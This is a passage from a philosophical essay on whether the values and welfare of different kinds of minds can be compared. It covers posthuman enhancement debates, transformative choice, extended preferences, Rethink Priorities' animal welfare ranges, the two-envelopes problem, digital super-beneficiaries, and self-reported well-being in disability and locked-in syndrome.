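Danaher also questions whether the boundary between species matters morally. If posthuman life has no value from a human perspective but great value from a posthuman one, we could simply adopt the posthuman perspective. Agar thinks the boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between cultures. Danaher replies that Agar has to show this, because it isn't obvious that leaving the human species would cross a morally significant line.

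Agar's best-known illustration comes from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people". The pod people keep their memories but lose love, ambition and other emotions. They are satisfied with their new lives and eager to convert everyone else. Agar says that being a pod person is not objectively bad, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards.

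Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, finds this convincing but thinks that species is irrelevant. He describes a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has a reason to prevent this, even though ruthless capitalists are human. Conversely, becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone who is already emotionally closed off and longs to lose his remaining feelings. Both cases depend on how important a value is to the person, not how typical it is of humans.

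Davies connects this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's *conservative bias*. Cohen thought we have some reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even if we could use the material to make a better one. People treat friends the same way, and someone who would abandon a friend for a slightly wittier one hasn't understood friendship. Agar predicts that a woman who became vastly more intelligent would lose interest in what she and her husband enjoy together, and that even if both were enhanced, their interests would probably diverge. Davies considers these predictions too pessimistic, and he finds the argument weaker than Agar supposes because some people would gladly accept the loss. He still thinks the argument should make many people hesitate.

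The same reasoning would have justified resistance to many changes that we now welcome. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* points out that white Southerners who defended segregation in the 1960s thought that racial integration threatened their fundamental values. Agar can reply that integration didn't turn anyone into a member of another species, but Davies can't use this reply because his version of the argument depends on personal values, and segregation was very important to some people. He would have to say that a segregationist had some reason to avoid changing his mind, but that other people's claims far outweighed it.

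### Chess, marathons and growing up

Danaher's *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) examines a further argument from Agar about why superhuman achievements mean little to us. "Veridical engagement" is the ability to imagine more or less accurately what it is like to do an activity. A modest chess player can read Garry Kasparov's notes and follow some of his thinking, but nobody can imagine thinking like Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997 and could examine 200 million positions per second. Agar says this is why people care more about human chess. For the same reason, he thinks people care about a marathon run in just over two hours but would care less about a 262-mile race between runners with oxygen-carrying machines in their blood.

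Danaher agrees about Deep Blue but not about the runners. He can imagine sprinting and he can imagine running for a very long time, so he sees little difficulty in combining them. His more serious objection is that Agar has explained why some things don't interest us, but not why we shouldn't value them. Most people can't imagine proving a deep theorem, but they don't conclude that mathematicians waste their time. Agar himself allows that superhumans might find their new abilities thrilling.

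Danaher also questioned Agar's comparison between enhancement and growing up. Parents stop an eight-year-old from joining the army, however good his reasons sound, because they expect the adult he becomes to know better. If a far more intelligent future self would judge our marriages and favourite novels worthless, perhaps we should defer to that self too.

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) replied that a future self has this authority only over someone who expects to become that self. Most children want to grow up, so the adult's opinion counts. A person who does not intend to become posthuman can ignore what a posthuman would think of her love of Jane Austen.

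This makes it too easy to escape a better-informed judge. Suppose a pill could keep a boy at the age of eight for ever, and he resolves to take it because he loves his toys. Most people would think he was making a mistake about his own good, even though he had made up his mind. Agar could say that growing up is part of a good life for a human, whatever the boy wants. But he would then be relying on a standard for the whole species, and would have to answer Davies's doubts about such standards.

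Danaher suggested that people could become posthuman gradually, with each stage closely linked to the one before. Agar answered that dementia is also gradual, yet people have good reason to resist it. His example shows that a change isn't good just because it is gradual, but enhancement may still be unlike dementia, which destroys abilities that the patient needs for almost anything she might value.

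Children born posthuman are a different case, because they would have no human values to lose. Agar accepts this and says there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee. His values only make it wrong for *him* to become either. So species-relativism, even if true, doesn't imply that a posthuman's life goes badly, or that other people have no reason to care how it goes.

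### Choices that change the chooser

If neither our present values nor our future ones automatically have authority, it is unclear how anyone could choose rationally between two very different lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) raises this problem in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, using the example of deciding whether to have a child.

On the standard account of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then chooses the action with the highest total. Paul argues that some experiences make this impossible because nobody can know what they are like without having them. She borrows the example of Mary, a scientist who knows all the scientific facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Before Mary leaves, she can't know what seeing red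 is like, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. An experience is *personally transformative* if it greatly changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually both.

In *The Transformative Experience* (2014), a talk, she imagines a single chance to become a vampire, one of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say that it is wonderful. Suppose a woman rates her human life at 10. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would rate life as a vampire at 20, and a 70 per cent chance that she would rate it at 0:

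expected value = 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6

That is less than 10, so she should stay human. Paul would object that the woman has no basis for these numbers. The objection applies to refusing as much as to accepting. According to Paul, a couple who stay childless because of what they expect parenthood to be like for them are not choosing rationally either.

*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which often gives us enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable we would find them. The woman has stayed up all night and been physically strong, so she may have some basis for her numbers. The argument helps less with Nagel's bat or the magnetic sculptures, which have much less in common with human life.

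Even perfect knowledge of the experience wouldn't solve the problem of changing preferences. Suppose the woman knows that as a vampire she would rate her life at 20, but the thought of it now disgusts her, so she rates it at −5. If she uses −5, she lets her present preferences decide what is good for a vampire who won't share them. If she uses 20, she should presumably also accept electrodes or conversion into a pod person, as long as the change would leave her satisfied enough. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't help her decide, because they would be just as enthusiastic if the change had only altered their tastes. Paul (2019) also questions such evidence. A hedonist would be less troubled, because if the vampires really feel more pleasure than they used to, their lives have improved.

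In Philosophy Break's summary, Paul's own proposal is to ask whether one wants to *discover* what the new life would be like. But curiosity is one of a person's present values, and a vampire may not share it. Curiosity is also not usually enough reason by itself, since few people would choose addiction to find out how it would change them.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks we probably have to act on our present values, but he adds that those values include some openness to change. For example, a student starting a philosophy degree may expect to care about different things by the end and look forward to that. This openness often makes ordinary choices manageable. Blackford doesn't think it is enough for something as drastic and unprecedented as radical enhancement, so he prefers small steps. Each step would be easier to judge than the whole change, although a series of small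 steps can end somewhere terrible, as Agar's example of dementia shows.

### A species without humour

These cases concern what a mind should become, but a mind can also ask what another mind's pleasures are worth when it has no prospect of sharing them. A commenter on *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* imagined a species that lacks some feeling humans care about, such as love or humour. He suggested that if someone invented the feeling, many members of the species would see no value in it. Aliens might dismiss human experiences in the same way, and he was convinced that they would be wrong.

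The post's author, who had proposed valuing other beings' experiences by how similar they are to human ones, disagreed. She said that humour happens to be valuable to humans, and that a world in which it had no value seems acceptable. The aliens would have different values from hers, but nobody could show that they were objectively mistaken.

The commenter then asked about aliens who see nothing bad in human torture because they have no corresponding experience. In a further example, aliens know the pain of stabbing but not of burning or drowning. They think a universe full of stabbings would be a tragedy, but see no reason to prevent people from burning. He said their error is failing to consider that good and bad experiences may exist outside the range they know.

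His argument doesn't require realism about value if the aliens already think that suffering matters whoever feels it. They are then misapplying their own standard because they don't know how burning feels, or don't believe that it feels bad. Humans could correct them with evidence, just as someone blind from birth can learn that a friend enjoyed a sunset. For humour, the commenter must assume that amusement feels good to humans, that good feelings are valuable whoever has them, and that the aliens accept this view of good feelings. If they do, they are wrong to call human laughter worthless, even though none of them will ever find a joke funny.

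But the aliens might know exactly how bad burning is for a human and still care only about feelings of their own kind. To call *them* mistaken, the commenter needs a standard that applies to them whether or not they accept it. Realists about value believe in such a standard, but he was not sure he had one. He conceded that a species devoted to torturing children could have a perfectly consistent morality, and that nothing in nature would refute that morality the way an experiment can refute a theory in physics.

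The post's author has to deny that there is any such standard. She also has to assume that the aliens would stay indifferent even if they were fully informed, because otherwise they would be wrong by their own standards. And she has to say the same about torture as about humour. This is less absurd than it sounds, because she can still think torture is terrible and do everything she can to stop the aliens, as long as she doesn't claim that they have overlooked something.

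Both sides also need to distinguish having a sense of humour from caring about those who have one. The aliens could reasonably refuse an operation that would make them laugh at jokes, for the reasons Agar gives for staying human. But that wouldn't justify jamming every comedy broadcast on Earth on the grounds that nothing of value would be lost.

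## Can the welfare of different kinds of mind be put on one scale?

Suppose the aliens who never laugh accept that laughter is good for humans. They have one spare radio frequency, which can carry either comedy for the humans or a signal that soothes the aliens' own young. Both broadcasts would do some good, so to choose between them the aliens need to know who would gain more. That requires measuring the welfare of both kinds of mind on one scale.

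In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish two sorts of comparison. A *level* comparison is about who is better off. For example, their companion paper says that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. A *unit* comparison, the sort needed in the case of the aliens, is about the size of gains and losses. For instance, the gap between Victoria and the slave is larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. Greaves and Lederman think it obvious that some comparisons of both sorts are true, and that no sane public policy could do without them.

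### What preferences leave open

Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller, and both a woman with a broken wrist and a bat with a torn wing want it. We can represent each one's preferences by giving higher numbers to the states they like better.

| | Without the dose | With the dose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Bat | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bat, every number times 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Bat, 100 added to every number | 101 | 103 | 2 |

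The three rows for the bat describe the same preferences, just as an engineer can rescale an agent's rewards without changing what it does. But in one row the bat gains less than the woman, in another it gains more, and in the last it is better off than she is even without the dose. Its preferences don't determine which row to use, so they fix neither the unit nor the zero point of its welfare.

Preferences about risk help us compare harms only within a single mind. Suppose the woman would accept at most a one-in-ten chance of a broken wrist to avoid a bruise she would otherwise be sure to get. We might conclude that a broken wrist is ten times as bad for her as a bruise, though some economists deny even this, because her choice may also reflect how she feels about risk. We still couldn't infer how bad her bruise is compared with the bat's.

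The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that observation can't settle how one person's welfare compares with another's. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected the utilitarian practice of counting everyone's happiness equally, saying he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but he saw no way to prove him wrong scientifically.

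Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, traces the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare to ordinalism, the doctrine that one thing is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, and that preferences are our only evidence of anyone's welfare. Broome has no doubt that we can make such comparisons, so he concludes that ordinalism must be wrong.

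A hedonist has more basis for comparing welfare because, as Greaves and Lederman point out, she can compare two people by how similar their brain states are. This is reasonable for the Brahmin and the untouchable, whose brains have the same parts. It helps less with a woman and a bat, and hardly at all with the alien whose brain passes information round a ring.

### Preferring to be someone else

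John Harsanyi tried to compare people's welfare using only their preferences. People ordinarily rank situations for themselves, such as eating meat or eating fish. In an *extended preference*, they rank combinations of a situation and a person whose tastes they would have in it. Someone might prefer eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, to eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes. If everyone ranked all such combinations the same way, the shared ranking could serve as a scale for comparing Makena's welfare with Laurence's.

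One worry is that extended preferences make no sense, since Makena can't be Laurence and knows it. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's belief is about who *he* is, so he need not believe the absurdity that Heimson is Hume. If people can have beliefs of this kind, they can also have preferences of this kind, and people often prefer things they know to be impossible. So a woman's preference for her own life over a bat's perhaps makes sense, though she may know too little about the bat's life to rank it well.

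It is harder to explain why everyone should have the *same* extended preferences. Singer's judge, who remembers life as a horse and as a human, could rank the two, but another judge might rank them the other way. Harsanyi answered that every difference in preference has a cause, such as genes or upbringing. Suppose one man prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi proposed adding the causes of their preferences to the description of each life. The men would then be comparing combinations of life, tastes and causal history, and he thought they would rank these alike because the same psychological laws apply to both men.

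Broome replies that a cause of a preference is not the same thing as an object of it, meaning what the preference is about. He imagines someone who cares more about comfort, and less about excitement, as she ages. This function represents her preferences:

U = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e

Here c is her comfort, e her excitement and t her age. If we divide U by t/100, we get another function:

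V = log c + (100/t − 1) · log e

At any given age, U and V rank every mixture of comfort and excitement in the same order, so they represent the same preferences. If she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both 20 and 80, U rises from about 3.8 to 4.0 between those ages, while V falls from about 18.9 to 5.0. Neither function contains any information about the age at which she is better off, because although her age determines what she prefers, the functions don't represent any preference about her age. If we read the numbers as her welfare anyway, U would imply that she is better off at 80, and V that she is better off at 20.

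Harsanyi's argument makes the same mistake with a longer list of causes. Broome, using himself as an example, says he would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because he values adding to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value it so much if he were a financial adviser. But he isn't one, and the causes of his own values still affect his preference when he thinks about the causes of other people's. Likewise, a human who ranks a bat's life, including the bat's tastes and evolutionary history, still ranks it with a human brain.

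Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If I took on *all* of another person's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for that person. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. Broome accepts this, but it doesn't follow that everyone must prefer the same lives. One life can hardly be better than another *because* a third person prefers it, and there may often be no fact about which is better. Broome doubts there is a fact about whether an academic's life is better than a financial adviser's, although he is sure that some lives are better than others.

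### Three ways to fail

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and they ask whether some way of combining them could still give a scale. To show the difficulty, suppose that a human and an alien each prefer summer to winter. Suppose also that everybody, including these two, would rather be the human in winter than the alien in summer, and would rather be the alien in winter than the human in summer. If we respect unanimous preferences, and also let each of the two decide which season is better for itself, we get this:

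1. The human in winter is better off than the alien in summer, because everybody agrees.
2. The alien in summer is better off than the alien in winter, because the alien prefers summer.
3. The alien in winter is better off than the human in summer, because everybody agrees.
4. The human in summer is better off than the human in winter, because the human prefers summer.

Going round the circle, the human in winter is better off than the human in winter, which is impossible.

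The circle arises only because the human and the alien each disagree with the other's taste in seasons. The human would rather be the alien in winter than the alien in summer. We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept each individual's own ranking of its possible lives, but people don't naturally do this. Greaves and Lederman imagine Olga, an academic who thinks so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they went unfulfilled. If we count her preference, we may have to overrule bankers about what is good for bankers, which a preference theory of welfare was supposed to avoid.

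We could instead require that rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one. Then whenever two rational people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better. If even one rational person in a country of millions thought education made life worse, we couldn't say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one. If minds were built very differently, we might not be able to rank any of their lives.

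The remaining option is to say that fully rational beings would agree about everything. Oddly, what Robert would rationally prefer could then change merely because Sarah exists. The account would also be circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that people are rational if they believe true things about arithmetic.

A partial scale might still be possible. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes an incomplete ordering of combined states of body and mind, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. We might then be able to say that a human in agony is worse off than a contented bat, but not whether a contented human is better off than a contented bat. That would be enough for the easiest decisions about other minds, but the vet would often have to choose between unranked cases.

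### Giving every mind the same range

We could also set the scale by decree. According to the *zero-one rule*, the worst state that each mind can be in counts as 0 and the best as 1:

scaled welfare = (u − worst) / (best − worst)

This removes the freedom that caused trouble for the vet. If we multiply all the bat's numbers by 10, or add 100 to them, the scaled figures stay the same.

The rule has a democratic appeal, since it gives nobody extra weight for claiming stronger feelings. The Brahmin and the untouchable each get a range of 1, but so does a fly, if it has preferences or feelings at all. Lifting a fly from its worst state to its best would then count for as much as lifting a human from the worst torture to the greatest joy. Under the rule, we ought to do this for two flies rather than for one human.

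Someone who thinks flies matter a great deal could accept this, but the rule also goes wrong within one life. Suppose a woman's welfare can range from −10 to 10, and a toothache lowers it by 2 points, a tenth of her range. A new drug then makes greater joys possible for her, raising the top of her range to 30. Her range is now 40 points, so those 2 points are only a twentieth of it. The toothache hurts as much as before, yet the rule implies that it has become half as bad. The rule is better understood as a way to share out influence, like giving each person one vote, than as a measure of how much anyone feels.

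Greaves and Lederman describe another rule that uses only the structure of each individual's preferences. We number the places in each individual's ranking of states and treat the same place as the same level of welfare. Suppose we count up from the worst and let ties share a place. If a fly distinguishes only 5 levels of good and bad and a human distinguishes 1,000, the fly's best state has the same welfare as the human's fifth worst. A human can therefore gain up to 999 levels and a fly only 4.

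The two rules use the same information about the fly and reach opposite conclusions. The second is questionable because telling more states apart doesn't make any of them more intense. A wine taster may rank hundreds of wines that a thirsty man would consider equally good, but that doesn't mean wine gives her more pleasure. Greaves and Lederman present the rule only as an example of a method that may do better than extended preferences. They also suggest it may be a basic fact that some desires are stronger than others, between individuals as well as within them. We would still need a way to measure that strength.

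### Estimating the range from evidence

The most developed attempt at measurement comes from Rethink Priorities, a research group that studied 11 kinds of farmed animal from 2021 to 2022. The group wanted to compare grants that help animals with grants that help people, so it estimated each animal's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time, as a fraction of the human range. It assumed that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

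Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the project's researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Animals may use them to gauge how good or bad something is, to weigh unlike things against each other, or to learn. Under each theory, animals that differ in certain abilities could also differ in how strongly they feel. The researchers chose about a hundred such *proxies*, including parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward. They then searched the scientific literature to judge whether each animal has each trait.

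Several models turned these judgements into welfare ranges, each with its own assumptions about how the traits matter. The project left some models out of its final figures, including an "Equality Model", because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. It also adjusted for how fast animals seem to experience time, based on how quickly a light can flicker before it looks steady to them. Finally, it reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

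Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains that a single figure, such as 0.45 for pigs, wouldn't show how uncertain the estimate was. So the project ran many simulations that varied the uncertain quantities. The table gives the middle result for some of the animals, on a scale where the human welfare range is 1. It also gives a low result, which 5 per cent of the simulations fell below, and a high result, which 5 per cent exceeded.

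| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The figure for chickens concerns how good or bad a moment can be, not a whole life, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. The total capacity for welfare over a life also depends on its length. An animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years has one sixteenth of the total capacity of a human who lives for 80.

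To use a welfare range, we also have to know where an animal falls within it. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, and that moving hens out of small cages raises them from −2.5 to −1.25. Each hen gains 1.25 points for as long as the change lasts. Since full human health is worth 50 points, forty hens together gain as much in a year as one human gains from a year of full health. The position of zero also matters, even once we know the size of the range. If a chicken's welfare ran from −9 to 1, it would still span 10 points, but the same move, from halfway to a quarter of the way down the negative part, would gain 2.25 points.

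### How far to trust the estimates

The intervals are very wide, and for octopuses the high figure is more than 300 times the low one. Rethink Priorities calls all the numbers placeholders and has more confidence in a few broad claims. For example, assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a 65 per cent chance that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are all within a factor of ten of the human range.

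Critics have objected to treating traits as either present or absent. Parental care in a hen is not the same as in a human, and some animals learn to give up an old reward much faster than others. Rethink Priorities accepts the criticism but says that the literature rarely allows finer scores and that inventing them would probably introduce a bias towards humans. Critics also object that bees rank above salmon. Rethink Priorities finds this implausible too, but it had no principled way to change the result and points out that the two intervals overlap a great deal.

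Another objection is that scientists rarely report that an animal *lacks* a trait, so the evidence makes animals look more capable than they are. Rethink Priorities replies that it counted missing evidence against the animals. It accepts that a discount of 25 to 50 per cent might be fair, but not one of 90 per cent. The estimates also assume hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most other theories too, so a different theory would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. Philosophers who think that friendship and knowledge make up most of a good human life will disagree.

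The project's weakest assumption seems to be that the proxies track intensity. A concept of oneself makes new kinds of suffering possible, such as shame, but it isn't obvious that it makes a burn hurt more. The project itself argues that animals' ranges may be close to ours because human abilities may add variety to our feelings rather than strength. If that is right, it is unclear why an animal with fewer of the traits should have a smaller range. The project admits that it has no independent check on its results that would let it drop the misleading proxies.

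This link is even weaker for artificial minds. A program may learn and make decisions without feeling anything, so adding up its abilities could give a large welfare range to something that has no welfare. Rethink Priorities later produced a Digital Consciousness Model (2025), which combines different theories of consciousness to assess the possible moral relevance of AI systems. Its report *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many digital minds there may be in the coming decades. Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, and makes one forecast from how people might use them and another from the supply of computer chips. Neither project puts a machine's welfare on the human scale.

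### Two envelopes

Even if we knew the probability of each possible welfare range, we might not be able to average the ranges. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 times a human's. The average is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, so a chicken seems to count for about half a human. If we measure humans in chicken units instead, a human's range is equally likely to be 100 or 1 times a chicken's, which averages 50.5. A chicken then seems to count for 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a human.

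If we can help either one human or ten chickens by a similar share of their ranges, helping the chickens does about five times as much good by the first calculation, and helping the human does about five times as much good by the second. The puzzle is named after an older one about two envelopes of money, one holding twice as much as the other. A similar calculation there seems to show that you should swap whichever envelope you hold.

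| What we hold fixed | If the chicken's range is 0.01 of a human's | If the ranges are equal | Average | Chicken as a share of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's range | human 1, chicken 0.01 | human 1, chicken 1 | human 1, chicken 0.505 | 0.505 |
| The chicken's range | human 100, chicken 1 | human 1, chicken 1 | human 50.5, chicken 1 | 0.02 |
| Neither | human 10, chicken 0.1 | human 1, chicken 1 | human 5.5, chicken 0.55 | 0.1 |

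Each row has the same probabilities and the same ratios. What differs is how much welfare the first possibility contains compared with the second. If we write k for the human's range in the first possibility, the chicken's share of a human is:

(k/100 + 1) / (k + 1)

We can get any answer between 0.01 and 1, depending on the k we choose. To average the possibilities, we have to know how a human under one possibility compares with a human under the other, and we can't work that out from the ratios between humans and chickens.

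In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that the puzzle has a solution only if our uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we have decided that what matters is how fast nerve cells fire in certain pleasure centres, and we have measured this in humans but not in elephants. We can then average over the possible elephant figures, because the human figure is the same in every case.

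But suppose we know all about both brains and are still unsure whether a bigger brain *ought* to count for more. We then have two moral views, each with its own units, and we could multiply all of one view's numbers by 1,000 without changing what it recommends. Tomasik considers this the same problem as comparing two people's welfare. He prefers to imagine a parliament where supporters of each view bargain over how to spend his money, rather than average the views.

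### Starting from our own pain

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that most of our uncertainty about animals is factual, and that we should use human welfare as the fixed unit of comparison. We know from experience how bad our own pain is, and discoveries about its mechanism don't change that. When scientists found that a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells rather than 100 billion, nobody concluded that toothache was less bad. When we wonder about chickens, we are asking how much they have of the kind of experience we know in ourselves.

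The post compares this to learning that ice is water. Someone who valued water would discover that the world had more of it than she had thought, but each glass would be worth as much as before. Similarly, if chickens turn out to suffer as we do, the world contains more suffering than we thought, but ours is as bad as it was. We can't use the chicken as the fixed unit, partly because chickens may feel nothing. If they feel nothing, a human is worth infinitely many chickens, and giving that possibility any weight makes the average infinite too.

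This proposal isn't self-serving, because whenever we are unsure of the ratio, averaging in human units gives the other mind a larger share than averaging in its own units does. The post does not claim to remove every difficulty, however. A woman may not know whether a certain pain is twice as bad for her as the frustration of a certain ambition, or only half as bad. If both are equally likely, whichever one she measures in units of the other comes out 1.25 times as bad on average. Where human experience gives several starting points like this, the post falls back on something like Tomasik's parliament.

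The most important objection is that any other mind could also use its own experience as the unit of measurement. Suppose a human and an alien each stub a toe, and each thinks it equally likely that the other's pain is ten times its own or a tenth of it. Each averages in its own unit, gets (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, and concludes that the other's pain is about five times as bad as its own. If they had one dose of painkiller, each would think the other should take it. They can't both be right about whose pain is worse, though neither has made a mistake in arithmetic or overlooked any evidence.

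According to the post, such disagreements are no more objectionable than other moral disagreements. But the human and the alien don't disagree about morality. They both want to relieve the worse pain, and they have the same evidence, except that each has felt only the pain in its own toe. Having felt that pain doesn't seem to give either of them the knowledge they need to compare the two. It is like opening an envelope and finding banknotes in a currency with no known exchange rate. In one sense, the human knows exactly what her own pain is like, but she doesn't know how bad it is compared with the alien's.

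Fixing the human unit therefore works best where some fact connects the two minds, as having nervous systems partly connects humans and chickens. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends Rethink Priorities' method against Tomasik. In the discussion of it, a commenter imagines that an AI might judge welfare entirely from outside. He says it could use a moral parliament, since it would have no experience of its own to use as a unit, and adds that humans start from a different position. That difference explains why humans use the human unit, but it gives the AI no reason to adopt it.

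### Minds with more welfare than ours

So far humans have been at or near the top of the scale. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) argue that engineers could build "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Such minds could be cheap to run and easy to copy, and they could have many more experiences in an hour. They might feel stronger pleasures than any of ours, since natural selection gave us feelings that helped our ancestors reproduce, not the best feelings physically possible. Engineers could also give them desires that are very easy to satisfy.

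Some of these advantages don't depend on how we compare one mind's feelings with another's. Suppose a digital mind has the same welfare range as a human but runs 1,000 times as fast, and somebody makes 1,000 copies of it. If the copies count as separate individuals, together they have a million minutes of experience every minute. Even under the zero-one rule, which says no mind can feel more than a human at any moment, the copies would together have a million times the weight of one person.

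Stronger pleasures are a different case, because under the zero-one rule they would not matter. Averaging over the possible ranges runs into the two-envelopes problem again. If a digital mind's range is equally likely to be the same as ours or 1,000 times as large, it counts for about 500 humans on average in human units. In its own units, a human's range is equally likely to be 1 or 0.001, so the mind counts for only about two humans. Starting from our own experience, as proposed, would therefore give the machine about 250 times as much weight as starting from its units. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios*, a post about how such minds might arrive, treats high and low welfare capacity as separate possibilities to prepare for.

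If we simply maximised total welfare, super-beneficiaries could have a claim to everything we own. Shulman and Bostrom look for an arrangement that doesn't depend on exactly how much weight we give to super-beneficiaries. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. The last option achieves nearly everything that someone who maximises total welfare could want. It might also be nearly as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds could be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would exceed all the wealth humans have now. But if the digital minds turned out to feel nothing, and welfare requires feeling, almost all of that wealth would have gone to beings it couldn't benefit.

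## How accurate are judgements about lives and minds unlike one's own?

Judgements about other people are easier to check than Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges for animals, because most people can report on their own lives. People differ in body and, to a smaller degree, in brain wiring. We can ask outsiders what a certain life is like and compare their answers with those of the people who live it.

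The comparison tests some claims better than others. A woman's report that she is happy is good evidence against an outsider's prediction that she would be miserable. It is much weaker evidence against an objective list theorist's claim that her life lacks something good, which may be meant to hold whether or not she misses it.

### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger write that most outside observers think these people live an undesirable daily existence. The disability paradox is the contrast between the two opinions.

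Nearly half of this group did not rate their lives so highly. But the paradox holds as long as many more disabled people are content than observers expect, even if they are not as happy as everyone else.

Albrecht and Devlieger concluded from the interviews that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with other people. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who use a feeding tube, rejects this explanation. It argues that people asked about their quality of life mention the good things they still experience and treat the disability as a fact of life, rather than weighing the good against the bad. Constant pain or an inability to communicate matters differently, because it prevents good experiences.

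If that is right, the outsider and the disabled person may be answering different questions. The outsider estimates what she has lost, while she describes her daily life. Both answers could be accurate, but the outsider's is a poor guide to how she feels.

### Locked-in syndrome

Few lives look worse from outside than life with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. In its classic form, patients can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited all 168 patients in a French association to fill in a questionnaire with a helper. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to include. They had lived with the condition for a median of eight years, and about half had recovered some speech.

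Each patient rated her present well-being from −5, the worst period of her life, to +5, the best period she remembered from before the stroke. Bruno and colleagues chose these anchors to discourage answers like "fine, under the circumstances".

Forty-seven patients, or 72 per cent, gave a rating of 0 or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, compared with −4 for the other 18. Most patients were comfortable with their personal relationships, but only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

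Bruno and colleagues warn that healthy people and medical professionals may assume life with locked-in syndrome is not worth living. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, reports that even caregivers and relatives underestimate patients' quality of life.

These errors can affect policy. Health economists often ask healthy people how many years in good health would be as good as a longer time with some condition. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with locked-in syndrome and two healthy years values a year with the syndrome at 0.2 of a healthy one. If she would adapt better than she imagines, her figure is too low, and a health service that relied on it would spend too little on keeping such patients alive.

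Fifty-eight per cent of the patients surveyed did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and even among the happy patients, only half wanted resuscitation. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the reports of happiness. The reports could still be true, since a person can enjoy her life and not want to risk surviving a cardiac arrest in a worse state. A choice about ending a life doesn't directly measure how good the life is, just as the artificial agent's choice about leaving its task didn't. Euthanasia was illegal in the patients' country, and only four of the 59 who answered the question about it said they wanted it.

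### Who answered

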